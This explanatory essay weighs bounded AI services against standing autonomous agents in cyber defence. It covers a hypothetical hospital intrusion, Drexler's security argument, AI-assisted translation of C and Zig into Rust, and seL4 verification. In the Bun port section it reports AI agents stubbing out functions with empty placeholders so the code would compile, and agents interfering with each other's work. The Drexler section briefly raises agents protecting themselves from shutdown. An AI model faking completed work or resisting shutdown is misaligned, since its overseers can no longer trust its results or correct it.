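# Preventing Cyberattacks or Responding to Them: Which Defences Need Autonomous AI Agents

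## How computer attacks unfold, and what autonomy means in defence

Computer security means protecting computers, networks and the data on them from people who have no right to access them. Defenders can remove weaknesses before anyone attacks, build systems so that a break-in at one point does little harm elsewhere, find and expel intruders, or try to convince attackers that an attack is not worthwhile. Artificial intelligence (AI) can help with each of these tasks, but they require very different amounts of autonomy. To repair one faulty piece of code, a program needs only the code, a time limit and someone to receive the result. A program that responds to an intruder may have to run all night, decide what to investigate next and disconnect machines without waiting for a person.

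Much of the worry about advanced AI is about systems that pursue broad goals over long periods with little supervision. Defence against a hostile, inventive opponent is one of the more plausible reasons to build such systems, so whether security needs them matters outside security too.

### An intrusion from first flaw to damage

A hypothetical hospital has about 2,000 computers. One of them, a server that receives scans and letters from outside clinics, can be reached from the public internet. The program on that server has a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. When a message is longer than the programmer expected, the program writes the excess over memory it should not change. The vendor published a corrected version, called a patch, nine days ago, but the hospital's small technical staff has not installed it yet.

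A criminal group has an exploit, which is a working method or program for using a flaw to take control of a system. On Friday evening the group uses it and can now run its own commands on the server. This flaw is called an n-day because the vendor had already disclosed and fixed it, so it remained only on unpatched machines. If the group had attacked before a fix existed, the flaw would have been a zero-day. The time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack, and the hospital can use it to estimate how long it can safely delay a patch.

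The file-transfer program runs under an account that can do little more than read incoming scans, so the intruders look for higher privileges, meaning permission to do more on the machine. By eleven that night, they have used a second weakness to gain an administrator's rights. An administrator of this server can also read a password that the technicians use for maintenance all over the building. The intruders use it to reach the backup server, then the machine that manages staff accounts, then the patient records. This spread from the first compromised machine or account to others is called lateral movement, and here it takes most of the weekend. On Sunday night the intruders copy out 300,000 patient records. At four on Monday morning they make the originals unreadable, and the day shift arrives to find a ransom demand and no access to appointments or scans.

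Real intrusions do not always follow this sequence. An attacker with a stolen password may not need a software flaw, and a spy may stay for months without damaging anything. But the sequence is common enough to show where each kind of defence acts.

Preventive hardening means changing a system before an attack, in this case before Friday, so that fewer attacks succeed or spread. The vendor could have prevented this flaw by writing the program in a memory-safe language, which guarantees that a program cannot read or write memory outside what it is entitled to use. It could have gone further and used formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Or a person or an AI could have found the flaw earlier and made sure the patch was installed. Any of these would have kept the group out.

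Some hardening is designed on the assumption that an intruder will get in. Under least privilege, each user, program or agent has only the permissions its task needs, so no single maintenance password would open every server. Compartmentalization divides a system into parts so that control of one does not give control of the others. Both reduce the blast radius, which is everything an intruder can reach or damage from one compromised part. In a hospital built this way, the group would have had only one file-transfer server and a day's worth of scans on Saturday.

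Active response means detecting, containing and removing an attacker during the attack. In this example, the opportunity to do so begins on Friday evening and has mostly passed by Sunday night. Suppose that at 11:20 on Friday a monitoring program records someone using the maintenance password from a machine no technician has ever used. This may be an intruder or a technician working late. Cutting off the server would stop an intruder, but if the alarm is false, the emergency department loses its incoming scans on a Friday night. Waiting for someone to check takes time, and how much time is available depends on how fast the attacker moves. Real attackers can move far faster than this invented group, which is the basis of the argument for automating the decision.

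Deterrence acts earlier than any of these, on the group's decision to attack a hospital. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making success unlikely, so good hardening contributes to it without further effort. Deterrence by punishment threatens consequences afterwards, and it depends on attribution, which means establishing who was responsible with enough confidence to act on it. A hospital can do little to punish attackers, so punishment falls mainly to police forces and governments. Some governments also act against attackers on the attackers' own machines before an intrusion begins.

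### Bounded services and standing agents

AI could take part at each of these points as either a bounded service or a standing agent. A bounded service does one specified task with limited time, resources and permissions, then hands over a result. For example, a tool might examine the file-transfer program, propose a repair and stop. A standing agent runs continuously toward a goal and chooses its own actions, like a system told to keep the hospital free of intruders and left to decide how.

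The idea of a bounded service comes mainly from the engineer Eric Drexler. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes services as typically optimized to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". *AI Services (CAIS)*, a short entry on the online forum LessWrong, contrasts such a service with an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

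A bounded system can still be capable. Drexler's favourite example is machine translation. To translate a chemistry textbook well, a system may have to know a great deal of chemistry and something about human motives, yet all it ever does is turn one string of characters into another. A bounded system can also act in the world. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a London talk that shares its title with the report, Drexler (2018) was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, and if it plans and interacts with the world. A self-driving car is an agent by that standard, but it is also a service, because the trip ends at a set destination. Whether a system acts therefore does not distinguish a bounded service from a standing agent. *Decomposing Agency* warns of a similar confusion, in which people reason about AI agents by picturing a very clever human,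 and so assume that "AI agents" form a natural class and that each one is an indivisible unit.

Drexler concedes that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. It is more useful to ask how long a particular defensive system runs, who sets its targets, what it may do without approval, and whether it may set its own sub-goals. The answers differ for three systems that the hospital might buy.

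| | Code-repair service | Automatic isolation tool | Standing defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does it run? | Until it hands over a patch | Continuously, in decisions that take seconds | Continuously, with a memory of earlier work |
| Who sets its targets? | A programmer names the program | Staff list machines and warning signs in advance | The system picks what to investigate |
| What may it do without approval? | Edit a copy of the code | Disconnect a listed machine | Disconnect machines, cancel passwords, change settings |
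| May it set its own sub-goals? | Only within the one repair | No | Yes |

The isolation tool, a common type of product, is hard to classify. It runs continuously, as a standing agent would, but it only follows the rule its owners wrote. A system can score high on one question and low on the rest, so readers learn rather little about a security product from the word "autonomous" alone.

Running continuously may not require a continuous agent. In the discussion under Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, a later essay, one commenter proposed that AI systems work in limited sessions. In each session, the system takes in a stream of input, produces its output and clears any short-term memory it no longer needs. A checker first confirms that the input resembles what the system met in training. The commenter thought that even a self-driving car could run this way, since the extra steps would add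 little delay. The scheme would be harder to apply to intrusions than to driving, because a defender that has cleared Friday's odd login from memory may not notice anything suspicious on Saturday, and an attacker has every reason to produce input unlike the training data.

Requiring a system to get its owner's approval before acting has drawbacks, and so does letting it act without approval. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, explains that people let a system choose its own means because, under uncertainty, they may be unable to specify every step beforehand. A driverless taxi would be useless to a passenger who had to specify each turn of the wheel, and it has no time to consult anyone when it must avoid a collision in a split second. People therefore give the system an end goal and some constraints, and let it decide the rest. The paper adds that human control shrinks as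 this autonomy grows, and that this loss of control creates new risks.

### Drexler's security argument

Drexler wrote his report in response to a then common view of advanced AI as a single system that is better than people at nearly everything, improves itself, and acts in the world to achieve its goals. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as comprehensive AI services (CAIS) instead, a growing collection of task-focused systems that includes services for developing new ones.

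From this he argued that agents with open-ended goals add little value. People want AI to drive the car, prove the theorem or disarm the opponent. Military and economic competition reward doing such tasks well, and in Drexler's view neither in itself requires a system that sets its own goals. If a collection of services can supply every capability and develop new ones on request, an open-ended agent can offer only the same functions combined in one opaque system, where engineers can no longer test them separately or set one against another. Such an agent is also more dangerous, because a system with an unlimited goal might gain a lot by accumulating resources or protecting itself from shutdown, while one with an assignment, a budget and a deadline gains nothing by doing so.

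He thought somebody would probably build such agents unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to achieve AGI. A world of services would therefore stay safe only if its defences held against capable and hostile agents. If only another open-ended agent could provide those defences, such agents would have a compelling value after all.

Drexler expects powerful AI services to exist before powerful AI agents do, which would give defenders time to prepare well before any attack, while they face no opponent of equal strength. They would use this time to run design contests between red teams, which look for attacks, and blue teams, which look for ways to block them. The simulations could give attackers methods that they may not really have, and give defenders as large a quantitative advantage as the designers choose. Defenders would then deploy the resulting systems with more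 than adequate equipment and computing power.

After that, defenders keep up enough surveillance to put a reliable upper limit on the physical capabilities of actors who can't be trusted. They also keep applying security measures to forestall threats, and Drexler expected well-designed measures to need milder restrictions than crude ones. Part of his defence therefore runs indefinitely, so its limits have to come from the answers to the other three questions, above all who sets the targets.

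This argument depends heavily on defenders having superior resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had listed hacking among the "superpowers" that a superintelligent system might have, defining a superpower as a capability far beyond that of the rest of civilization combined. Drexler pointed out that, by this definition, a system with astonishing skill at breaking into computers has no superpower if the defenders have comparable skill, more hardware and a head start. He added that practical operating systems can already offer mathematically proven security guarantees, and cited seL4 as the example.

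Speed is the usual reason for taking people out of a decision. Drexler accepted this reason for what he called tactics. In missile guidance, high-frequency trading or the launch of a defensive missile, a side that insists on human reactions may lose, and competition will push people to hand over control. He thought strategy was different because it unfolds slowly, its stakes are higher and its criteria are often unclear. An AI system that can make excellent strategic decisions can equally well give a person excellent options to choose from. A strategy chosen deliberately can also allow a quick reaction. United States nuclear strategy took decades of planning and revision, and it provides for a counterstrike within a very short time. A leader in a hurry could choose from a few options on instinct, and a strategy that people approved in advance could allow great flexibility in an emergency.

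Most of this concerns the security of the physical world against superintelligent systems. Computer networks come up only in a parenthetical remark about proved operating systems, and Drexler himself called the whole an abstract sketch that raises more questions than it can explore. The argument needs adapting for a hospital, because no hospital has an overwhelming advantage in resources over the criminals who attack it. Software vendors, cloud companies and governments would have to prepare on its behalf. The standing defender in the table is also far more limited than the self-improving AGI Drexler had in mind, so an argument that the world can do without that AGI does not automatically show that it can do without a standing defender.

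Drexler has since revised his view of agents, but not this argument. In his update, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, he wrote that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind AI chatbots, suggest that general agents are easier to develop than he had supposed, and that people will likely build them. He also accepted that LLMs weaken his original point that broad competence in a single system would be hard to engineer. The update skips sections 26 to 37 of the report, which include the security argument in sections 27, 29 and 32.

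He returned to defence in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of a later series of essays. He still holds that no undertaking, grand or narrow, requires "free-running agents pursuing open-ended objectives". He expects AI to write code together with a proof of its correctness, which a checker then accepts or rejects. He also foresees coordinated deployment of defensive systems on a scale that makes attacks pointless. He presents these as conditional hopes about what AI could make possible.

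### The objection that attackers adapt

Critics of this picture argue that a security system, unlike a bridge, faces an opponent who can study its design. Once the defence is in place, an attacker can probe it, learn what it misses and come back with something new. Design contests explore the attacks that the designers, or their AI systems, could think of at the time. If the defence then changes only when a person commissions a new service, the attacker has until then to work. If each unusual step needs approval, the attacker can time the attack for hours when approval is slow.

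The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives a general form of this worry in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which compares "tool AIs", which answer and advise, with "agent AIs", which act. Gwern argues that people who use agents will beat people who use tools for two reasons. Agents do more, because nobody has to carry out their advice for them. They also become more intelligent, because they learn to choose actions that improve their own thinking, such as deciding which new data to acquire. Applied to security, this argument implies that a defender who uses AI only for advice will lose to an attacker who lets it act. However, the argument applies most directly to tools that only advise, and Drexler's services can act. Both of Gwern's advantages come from choosing actions well, so an agent that runs for one night on a fixed budget could have much of both.

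In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler contrasted agents with open-ended goals and organized groups of AI systems with bounded tasks. A critical commenter asked what stops anybody from giving a single agent a time limit and a budget. The commenter also doubted that bounded parts add up to a bounded whole, since corporations full of decent people can still drift toward ends that none of them would choose. Drexler had conceded some of this in 2019, when he wrote that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended and that the conditions for avoiding it needed further study. Such behaviour could plausibly arise in a security operation where monitoring, diagnosis and isolation services each pass work to the next around the clock.

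Even *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by a long-standing admirer, notes that Drexler has little to say on some questions, including in what circumstances people would want agents if they already had plenty of powerful non-agentic AI.

The two camps are closer on speed than the word "agent" suggests. In the 2018 talk, Drexler chose a hard case, AI in military action, and wanted tactics carried out "with AI speed and flexibility and intelligence". Commanders would set the trade-offs, such as the effect on enemy forces against the danger to civilians, and choose among plans that fit them. *The Open Agency Model* also accepts single agents for narrow tasks with fast decision cycles, and reserves its divided structure for large projects that people coordinate over time.

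At the hospital, Drexler and his critics could both let software cut off the file-transfer server at 11:20 on Friday night. They would disagree about what should happen if, an hour later, the same intruders turned up in the account of an equipment supplier that no one had thought to put on any list. In Drexler's arrangement, the system would report the discovery to whoever is on call and offer options, or act within a policy the hospital had already approved. His critics would want the system to decide for itself to pursue the intruders into the supplier's account, and to continue for as long as they keep moving.

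## Replacing unsafe code with memory-safe code

The flaw in the hospital's file-transfer program is a memory error, a very common kind. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, an account of work at the chip maker Intel, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) attribute up to 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities to memory errors. Programmers can repair these errors one at a time, but rewriting the program in a memory-safe language removes nearly all of them, including those that nobody has found.

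This is a good reply to the objection that attackers adapt, because defenders do not have to guess which memory flaw an attacker will try next, and no system has to watch for it afterwards. Vander Stoep (2025) adds in *Rust in Android* that these flaws are unusually useful to attackers, who can chain several together to get past a system's other protections. Removing them therefore makes those protections more effective.

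Attackers will still look for other kinds of flaws. The Log4j flaw of 2021, which exposed critical systems around the world, was in a library written in Java, a memory-safe language.

### Two memory flaws and how Rust prevents them

A computer's memory is like a long row of numbered boxes, each holding one character. The file-transfer program reserves boxes 1 to 8 for the name of the clinic that sent a scan, and box 9 records whether the sender is an administrator. If a message arrives with a nine-character name, a program written in C copies all nine characters unless the programmer included a length check. The ninth character then replaces the record in box 9, which changes the sender's permissions. This error is called a buffer overflow.

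A use-after-free occurs when a program uses memory it has already released. Suppose a program reserves boxes 20 to 29 for the details of a scan, then releases them. Another task reserves the same boxes and stores a password there. But the program still has a pointer, a note of where the scan's details used to be. If it follows that pointer to display the scan, it displays the password instead.

Languages such as Python and C# avoid the second mistake with a garbage collector, a background process that reclaims memory only when nothing refers to it. Jacobs explains in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks* that garbage collection causes delays that a phone's modem cannot tolerate. Rust, a newer language, has no garbage collector. Its compiler, which translates source code into machine code, does most of the checking before the program runs.

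Every value in Rust has exactly one owner, usually a named variable. When the owner goes out of use, the program frees the memory automatically, and only once. Other parts of the program may borrow the value through a reference. Either many of them may read it or a single one may change it, but never both at the same time, and no reference may outlast the value it refers to. Four lines are enough to break that last rule:

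```rust
let scan = String::from("chest X-ray");
let note = &scan;        // note borrows scan
drop(scan);              // this gives scan's memory back
println!("{}", note);    // note no longer refers to anything
```

This program will not compile because the last line uses `note` after the third line has freed the memory. The equivalent C program would normally compile, and it might seem to work for years.

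Preventing an overflow usually requires a check while the program runs. The compiler can reject a position that is provably out of range, but the length of a message is unknown until it arrives. Rust stores each array's length with the array and checks every access that the compiler could not prove safe in advance. This check would stop the program before the nine-character name changed box 9. The hospital would lose its incoming scans until the server restarted, which is a real problem in an emergency department, but the sender would gain no control.

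Some code cannot pass these checks. A program that controls hardware or calls a library written in C has to handle raw memory addresses, and the compiler cannot check whether they are valid. Rust lets programmers put such code in a block marked `unsafe`. Inside the block, they can do a few things Rust otherwise forbids, such as reading or writing memory at a raw address, and they are responsible for doing them correctly. Vander Stoep points out that most of Rust's other checks still apply there.

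Safe Rust code can still have memory-safety bugs if the unsafe code it depends on is faulty. Arvinte and Cornelius write that Rust code that compiles is memory-safe if neither it nor anything it depends on uses `unsafe`. Few real programs meet that condition, because Rust's standard library contains unsafe code. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reported that Microsoft researchers had used an AI tool to find memory-safety bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries. In some cases, a program written in safe Rust could trigger undefined behaviour, which means that Rust no longer guarantees anything about what the program will do. Still, a reviewer looking for memory-safety bugs in Rust code can concentrate on the blocks marked `unsafe` and the code they rely on, whereas in a C program such a bug could be on almost any line.

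### Google's results with Android

Google has tested this approach on a very large scale in Android, its phone operating system. Its developers write new code in memory-safe languages and mostly leave the existing C and C++ in place instead of rewriting it all. The reasoning is that code that is no longer being developed slowly becomes safer as people find and fix its flaws, while new code introduces new ones.

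In *The Great Refactor*, a proposal for translating old code with AI, Bradley and Sastry note that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities over six years. In 2025, the share fell below 20% for the first time, according to Vander Stoep. That figure covers Google's own code and third-party open-source code. It was published about two months before the end of the year, but was unlikely to change much because of Android's 90-day patching window.

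Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines. He describes this as a reduction of more than 1,000 times, although the two figures differ by a factor of about 5,000.

The ratio rests on one flaw, so it could change quickly. Four more flaws in the same code would lower it to 1,000, and 49 more would lower it to 100. Researchers and attackers have also had much longer to search the C and C++ code, and AI tools like Microsoft's may now find flaws in Rust code that people missed. But even a hundredfold improvement would be a strong reason to use Rust.

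The one flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust in CrabbyAVIF, a component that reads AVIF images. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 8.1 out of 10 on a standard scale and reports that it could have let an attacker run code on a phone remotely. Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would have stopped an attacker from using the flaw anyway, because a program crashes if it runs into the forbidden areas that Scudo places around large blocks of memory. However, not every Android phone uses Scudo, and Google was still working with manufacturers to make it mandatory.

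About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Google's data suggest that even this code has fewer memory flaws per line than C or C++. Vander Stoep is not sure why, but he thinks it may help that programmers keep the blocks small and reviewers give them extra attention.

One weakness of leaving old code to age is that some flaws survive for a long time. In November 2026, Google fixed 216 flaws in Android. The worst, according to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026), was a buffer overflow in C++ code that makes preview images, and an attacker might have used it to take over a phone without its owner touching anything. The file containing the flaw has a 2017 copyright notice, but it is unclear when the flaw was introduced.

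Google has also begun to replace old code that attackers can easily reach. A phone's modem is in effect a separate computer running tens of megabytes of code, mostly C and C++, and Jacobs considers a complete rewrite unrealistic in the near term. In the Pixel 10, Google replaced only the part that reads answers from the internet's address system with an existing Rust library, which added about 371 kilobytes. In Help Net Security's *Google makes it harder to exploit Pixel 10 modem firmware*, a Google engineer warns that other critical memory flaws may remain in the rest of the modem.

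### Translating C with AI, step by step

Until recently, few organizations could afford to translate their old code. Bradley and Sastry estimate that moving even a moderately sized C program to Rust typically took scarce, expensive engineers several person-years. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the United States military, now pays several teams to automate the work under a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust). Intel's IDEAS is one of the resulting tools.

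IDEAS first uses conventional software, with no AI, to split the C program into individual functions, data structures and global variables. The software orders these pieces so that each comes after the pieces it relies on. Pieces that rely on each other are processed as a group.

For each piece, fixed rules then select the relevant Rust from earlier steps and examples of C code that uses the piece. The language model uses this material to write a Rust version of the piece. It needs the examples because a C data structure may contain a pointer without stating the type of data it points to, and only a function elsewhere in the program may show that the data is a table.

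IDEAS starts every translated file with a line that makes the compiler reject unsafe code. When a build fails, IDEAS prompts the model again, up to a set number of attempts.

IDEAS then tests whether the new piece behaves like the old one. The model writes a thin wrapper that lets the remaining C code call the Rust, and IDEAS replaces the original piece with the new one. If the half-translated program fails any of its tests, the model translates that piece again from scratch. The wrappers need unsafe code to handle C's raw addresses, but IDEAS can discard them once the whole program is in Rust. A developer then reviews and improves the remaining code.

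Arvinte and Cornelius tried IDEAS on 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each, which evaluators at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had chosen because they use memory in difficult ways. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, 73 of the 80 translations passed all their tests, and 75 did when the model also received test results during translation. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 63 passed without test results and 70 passed with them. These success rates are high, and more capable models were available by then. But some of the projects had only one test, so passing every test is sometimes weak evidence that a translation is correct.

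A larger program showed how much the quality of the translation depends on tests. The Intel researchers translated an example program from libgit2, a library for tracking changes to files, and deliberately left out its tests. IDEAS turned about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust that compiled and contained no unsafe blocks but did not work properly. The help command ran, but the command that shows who last changed each line of a file crashed at once. In one place the translation compared the addresses of two items instead of their contents, and several file-handling functions were empty placeholders.

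A developer working with an AI coding assistant fixed these faults in about eight hours, for $6.50 in model use. Afterwards the program completed its official benchmark without crashing, and the repaired command gave exactly the right output on one large collection of files. These tests fall far short of checking the whole program.

Many old C programs have few usable tests, so Intel's researchers also had an AI agent using Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 C libraries, none longer than 3,500 lines. On average, the tests cost $13 per library and covered 88% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take at each decision. They were as useful for guiding translation as tests written by experts.

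Tests can compare the original program with its translation only on the cases that are run. Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* describes ForCLift, another TRACTOR project, which is funded by a $5 million award to four universities in the United States and Britain. The researchers are building mathematical models of what C and Rust programs mean, so that software can prove that a translation preserves the behaviour that matters. Alvin Cheung, one of the project's leaders, called the translation of C to Rust a "complex and unsolved problem" when the award was announced.

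### The port of Bun

By far the largest of these translations was of Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a newer language than C that also leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, whose unreleased model did much of the work, so he has a reason to present the result favourably. Outside evidence supports at least one of his claims, that Anthropic had shipped the Rust version inside its coding product, Claude Code. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy.

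Sumner first talked with the model for about three hours, and the discussion produced a guide to expressing Zig's patterns in Rust. AI agents then worked out how long each item of data had to stay in memory, since Rust requires the code to make this clear. After a trial on three files, he started on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the translator's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections. At one point the code had about 16,000 compiler errors, which 64 agents divided among themselves. They then worked through the failing tests until Bun's whole test suite, with more than a million checks, passed on every supported system.

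At list prices, the model use would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the same work by hand. The new version fixes 128 bugs that remained in the old one. It is also known to have broken 19 things that used to work, all of which the team has fixed.

About 4% of the new Rust code is in unsafe blocks, mostly single lines that deal with C or C++ libraries. Bun still includes those libraries, along with the one-fifth of its own code that was already in C++. The port therefore removed much of Bun's exposure to memory flaws, but not all of it.

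### Hidden changes, awkward code and maintenance

The regressions show how a translation can look right and still be wrong. Both Zig and Rust let programmers write an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, but the kind of Rust assertion that the agents chose runs only in the development version of a program. One of Bun's assertions also added a file to a list. The released program therefore never added the file, and a feature for web developers sometimes broke, although it worked in the development version.

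In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, doubts that the tests could justify the port. They had missed so many bugs in the old code, and he says no person had reviewed the million new lines. Sumner had read a lot of the code himself, and two AI reviewers had checked each file, but he could not have read all of it closely in 11 days.

Kelley is right that passing the tests does not show that the two programs behave identically, but most of the security gain does not depend on the tests. The compiler checks the safe code for memory errors regardless of how good the tests are. The agents copied a bug from the Zig code that could have caused a write just past the end of an array. The old version on Mac and Linux had no check to prevent this, whereas the Rust version stopped with an error.

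Another worry is that translated code is unidiomatic, meaning that an experienced Rust programmer would not write it that way. Sumner accepted this because he wanted the new code to follow the Zig line by line, so that his team would recognize it and could improve it gradually. IDEAS also puts safety and correctness ahead of style, although it tries to choose good data structures early because a bad choice can cause problems in every function that later uses them. Bradley and Sastry would have AI improve the design during translation where appropriate. This could produce better code, but reviewers would find it harder to tell deliberate improvements from accidental changes.

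Someone also has to maintain the new code. In Android, Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google has to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. These figures are encouraging, but they describe code that a company with many trained engineers was developing in Rust. A volunteer who has maintained a C library for twenty years may not know Rust, and may not want to take over a machine-translated version.

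### Translating 100 million lines

Bradley and Sastry propose a non-profit organization that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030, for about $100 million. It would start with libraries that many other programs depend on but few people maintain. OpenSSL, for example, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, had five core developers in 2014, when a memory flaw called Heartbleed exposed at least half a million servers. The budget includes $10 million in grants for maintainers and pays for five staff to help projects adopt the new versions.

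The project would save an estimated $2 billion. This assumes that attackers exploit one vulnerability in 200 and that each attack costs $4.8 million on average. The estimate is very sensitive to both numbers.

The cost of the AI looks manageable. Translating libgit2 cost about two cents per line of C, and translating Bun cost about 31 cents per line of Zig. At those rates, 100 million lines would cost between $2 million and $31 million, and the proposal budgets $5 million. Checking the translations would be much harder. The budget covers 15 Rust engineers to validate them over five years, so each would be responsible for more than 5,000 lines every working day, which is too many to review carefully. The plan therefore depends on automatic checks that are better than ordinary tests, and Bradley and Sastry say the organization would have to develop these checks.

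They also acknowledge that better code helps only where people install it. The hospital would have to wait for its vendor to adopt the translated library and then install the update. It still hadn't installed the last patch after nine days.

### How much autonomy translation needs

Translation with IDEAS is a clear case of a bounded service. A person specifies the program, and IDEAS runs until it has translated the last piece or used up its attempts. The model cannot choose which piece comes next, decide where its output goes or run the partly translated program, so it cannot set sub-goals beyond translating the current piece. The agent that writes tests has more freedom because it can edit files and run commands, but it works in a sealed environment that contains a single C project.

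Each AI agent that worked on Bun's port had a small, fixed task, such as repairing the errors in one part of the code, and the work ended when the list of errors or failed tests was empty. The port looked more like a standing agent because dozens of agents worked day and night for 11 days, but using 64 agents made the work faster without giving any of them a broader goal. Sumner wrote the instructions, watched the results, changed the process when it went wrong and made the final decision to merge the new code.

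The agents chose how to carry out their tasks, and some chose badly. When Sumner wanted every part of the program to compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders that compiled but did nothing. He told the reviewing agents to reject long excuses for workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours. Other agents interfered with each other's work, so he prohibited the commands responsible. Because some tests could overload the machine, he used the operating system to limit memory and processor use instead of relying on instructions. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Agents can cause damage while carrying out a fixed task, so even bounded services need technical limits on what they can access.

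Since the port, the team has added a fuzzer, a program that feeds altered inputs to software to make it fail. It tests Bun's parsers around the clock and sends each bug it finds to Claude, which reproduces the fault and proposes a repair. The process has no end date, but it only targets bugs in Bun, and a person reviews every repair. By July 2026, 100 billion test runs had led to about 15 proposed repairs.

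## Proving software correct

Testers can try the hospital's file-transfer program with names of five, eight and nine characters, but they can't try every message an attacker might send. Formal verification produces a proof that holds for every possible input, much as a proof in geometry applies to every triangle.

Memory-safe languages rule out one kind of flaw in advance. A proof can rule out violations of any property that someone can state precisely and prove the software has. The guarantee covers only that property and depends on assumptions, usually that the compiler and processor work correctly. Within those limits, it holds however much attackers improve.

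### A copy that cannot overflow

The specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, and the implementation is the program itself. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the implementation meets the specification. A separate program, called a proof checker, confirms that every step follows the rules of logic.

The C function below could copy the clinic's name in the file-transfer program. It copies `n` characters from the message, `src`, into `dst`, where the program has reserved `m` boxes. C counts from zero, so if `m` is 8, the reserved boxes are `dst[0]` to `dst[7]`, and the next box, `dst[8]`, records whether the sender is an administrator.

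```c
int copy(char *dst, size_t m, const char *src, size_t n) {
    if (n > m) return 0;              // too long: refuse
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        dst[i] = src[i];
    return 1;
}
```

A specification for this function could have three parts:

- If n ≤ m, the function returns 1, and afterwards `dst[j]` equals `src[j]` for every j from 0 to n − 1. It changes no other memory.
- If n > m, the function returns 0 and changes no memory at all.
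- The function always finishes.

The second part is easy to prove because the function returns before it writes anything. The loop is harder because n could be any number, so nobody can follow every pass. The proof instead uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after each one. Here the invariant is that i is at most n, the first i boxes of `dst` match the message, and all other memory is unchanged.

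Before the first pass, i is 0, so the invariant is true because there is nothing to match. Each pass writes to `dst[i]`. The loop runs only while i < n, and the first line has ruled out n > m, so i < m and the write is inside the reserved boxes. That box now matches the message, and when i goes up by one the invariant is true again. When the loop stops, i equals n, and the invariant is then what the specification requires. The loop must stop because n − i falls by one on each pass and cannot go below zero.

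If the programmer had typed `n > m + 1` by mistake, a nine-character name would get past the check. The proof would then fail, because it needs i < m and can only establish i ≤ m. The proof also assumes that `src` and `dst` do not overlap, which is easy to miss. If they did, a write could change part of the message before the program copied it. Any code that calls the function would have to prove that they do not overlap.

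Leaving something out of the specification can be as serious as a mistake in the code. If the specification only prohibited writing outside the reserved boxes, a function that refused every name would satisfy it.

### Why an untrusted AI can write the proof

Finding the invariant takes some thought, but checking it is mechanical. In large programs, finding the invariants has required people with years of training, and AI can now take over this work.

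The AI does not have to be reliable or honest. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. In *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*, Drexler notes that success has an exact criterion, as in a game of Go, so a model can practise without limit. Every proof the checker accepts is also a correct example for training the next model. A bad idea wastes computing time but causes no error in the result.

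Only the checker therefore has to be trusted, and it can be small. Lean, a programming language and tool for writing proofs, has a small core that does the final checking, called a kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). Checkers can have bugs too, so Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, hosts several kernels written independently by different people. If they give different results for the same proof, at least one of them has a bug.

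### seL4

The best-known program proved correct is seL4, which Drexler cited in his security argument. It is an operating-system kernel, the part of the system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can undermine everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does as little as possible itself. It isolates programs from each other, controls which of them may communicate, and leaves jobs such as running the network card to ordinary programs.

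In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification sets out what each request to the kernel should achieve, the middle specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what runs. They then proved refinement, which means that the C code never does anything the abstract specification does not allow. They did this in two proofs, one between the C code and the middle specification and one between the middle and abstract specifications. In each proof, they matched states of the more detailed level with states of the more abstract one, and showed that from any matching pair, every step the detailed level can take has a counterpart that leads to another matching pair. The match therefore holds over a run of any length.

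If the proof's assumptions hold, the seL4 kernel never crashes, never gets stuck in an endless loop, and cannot be taken over through a malformed request. The proof covers anything that programs running on seL4 might do, including things that only an attacker would try.

The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created it, the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and left out the code that starts the kernel. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code and hardware were correct. The proof was 200,000 lines long.

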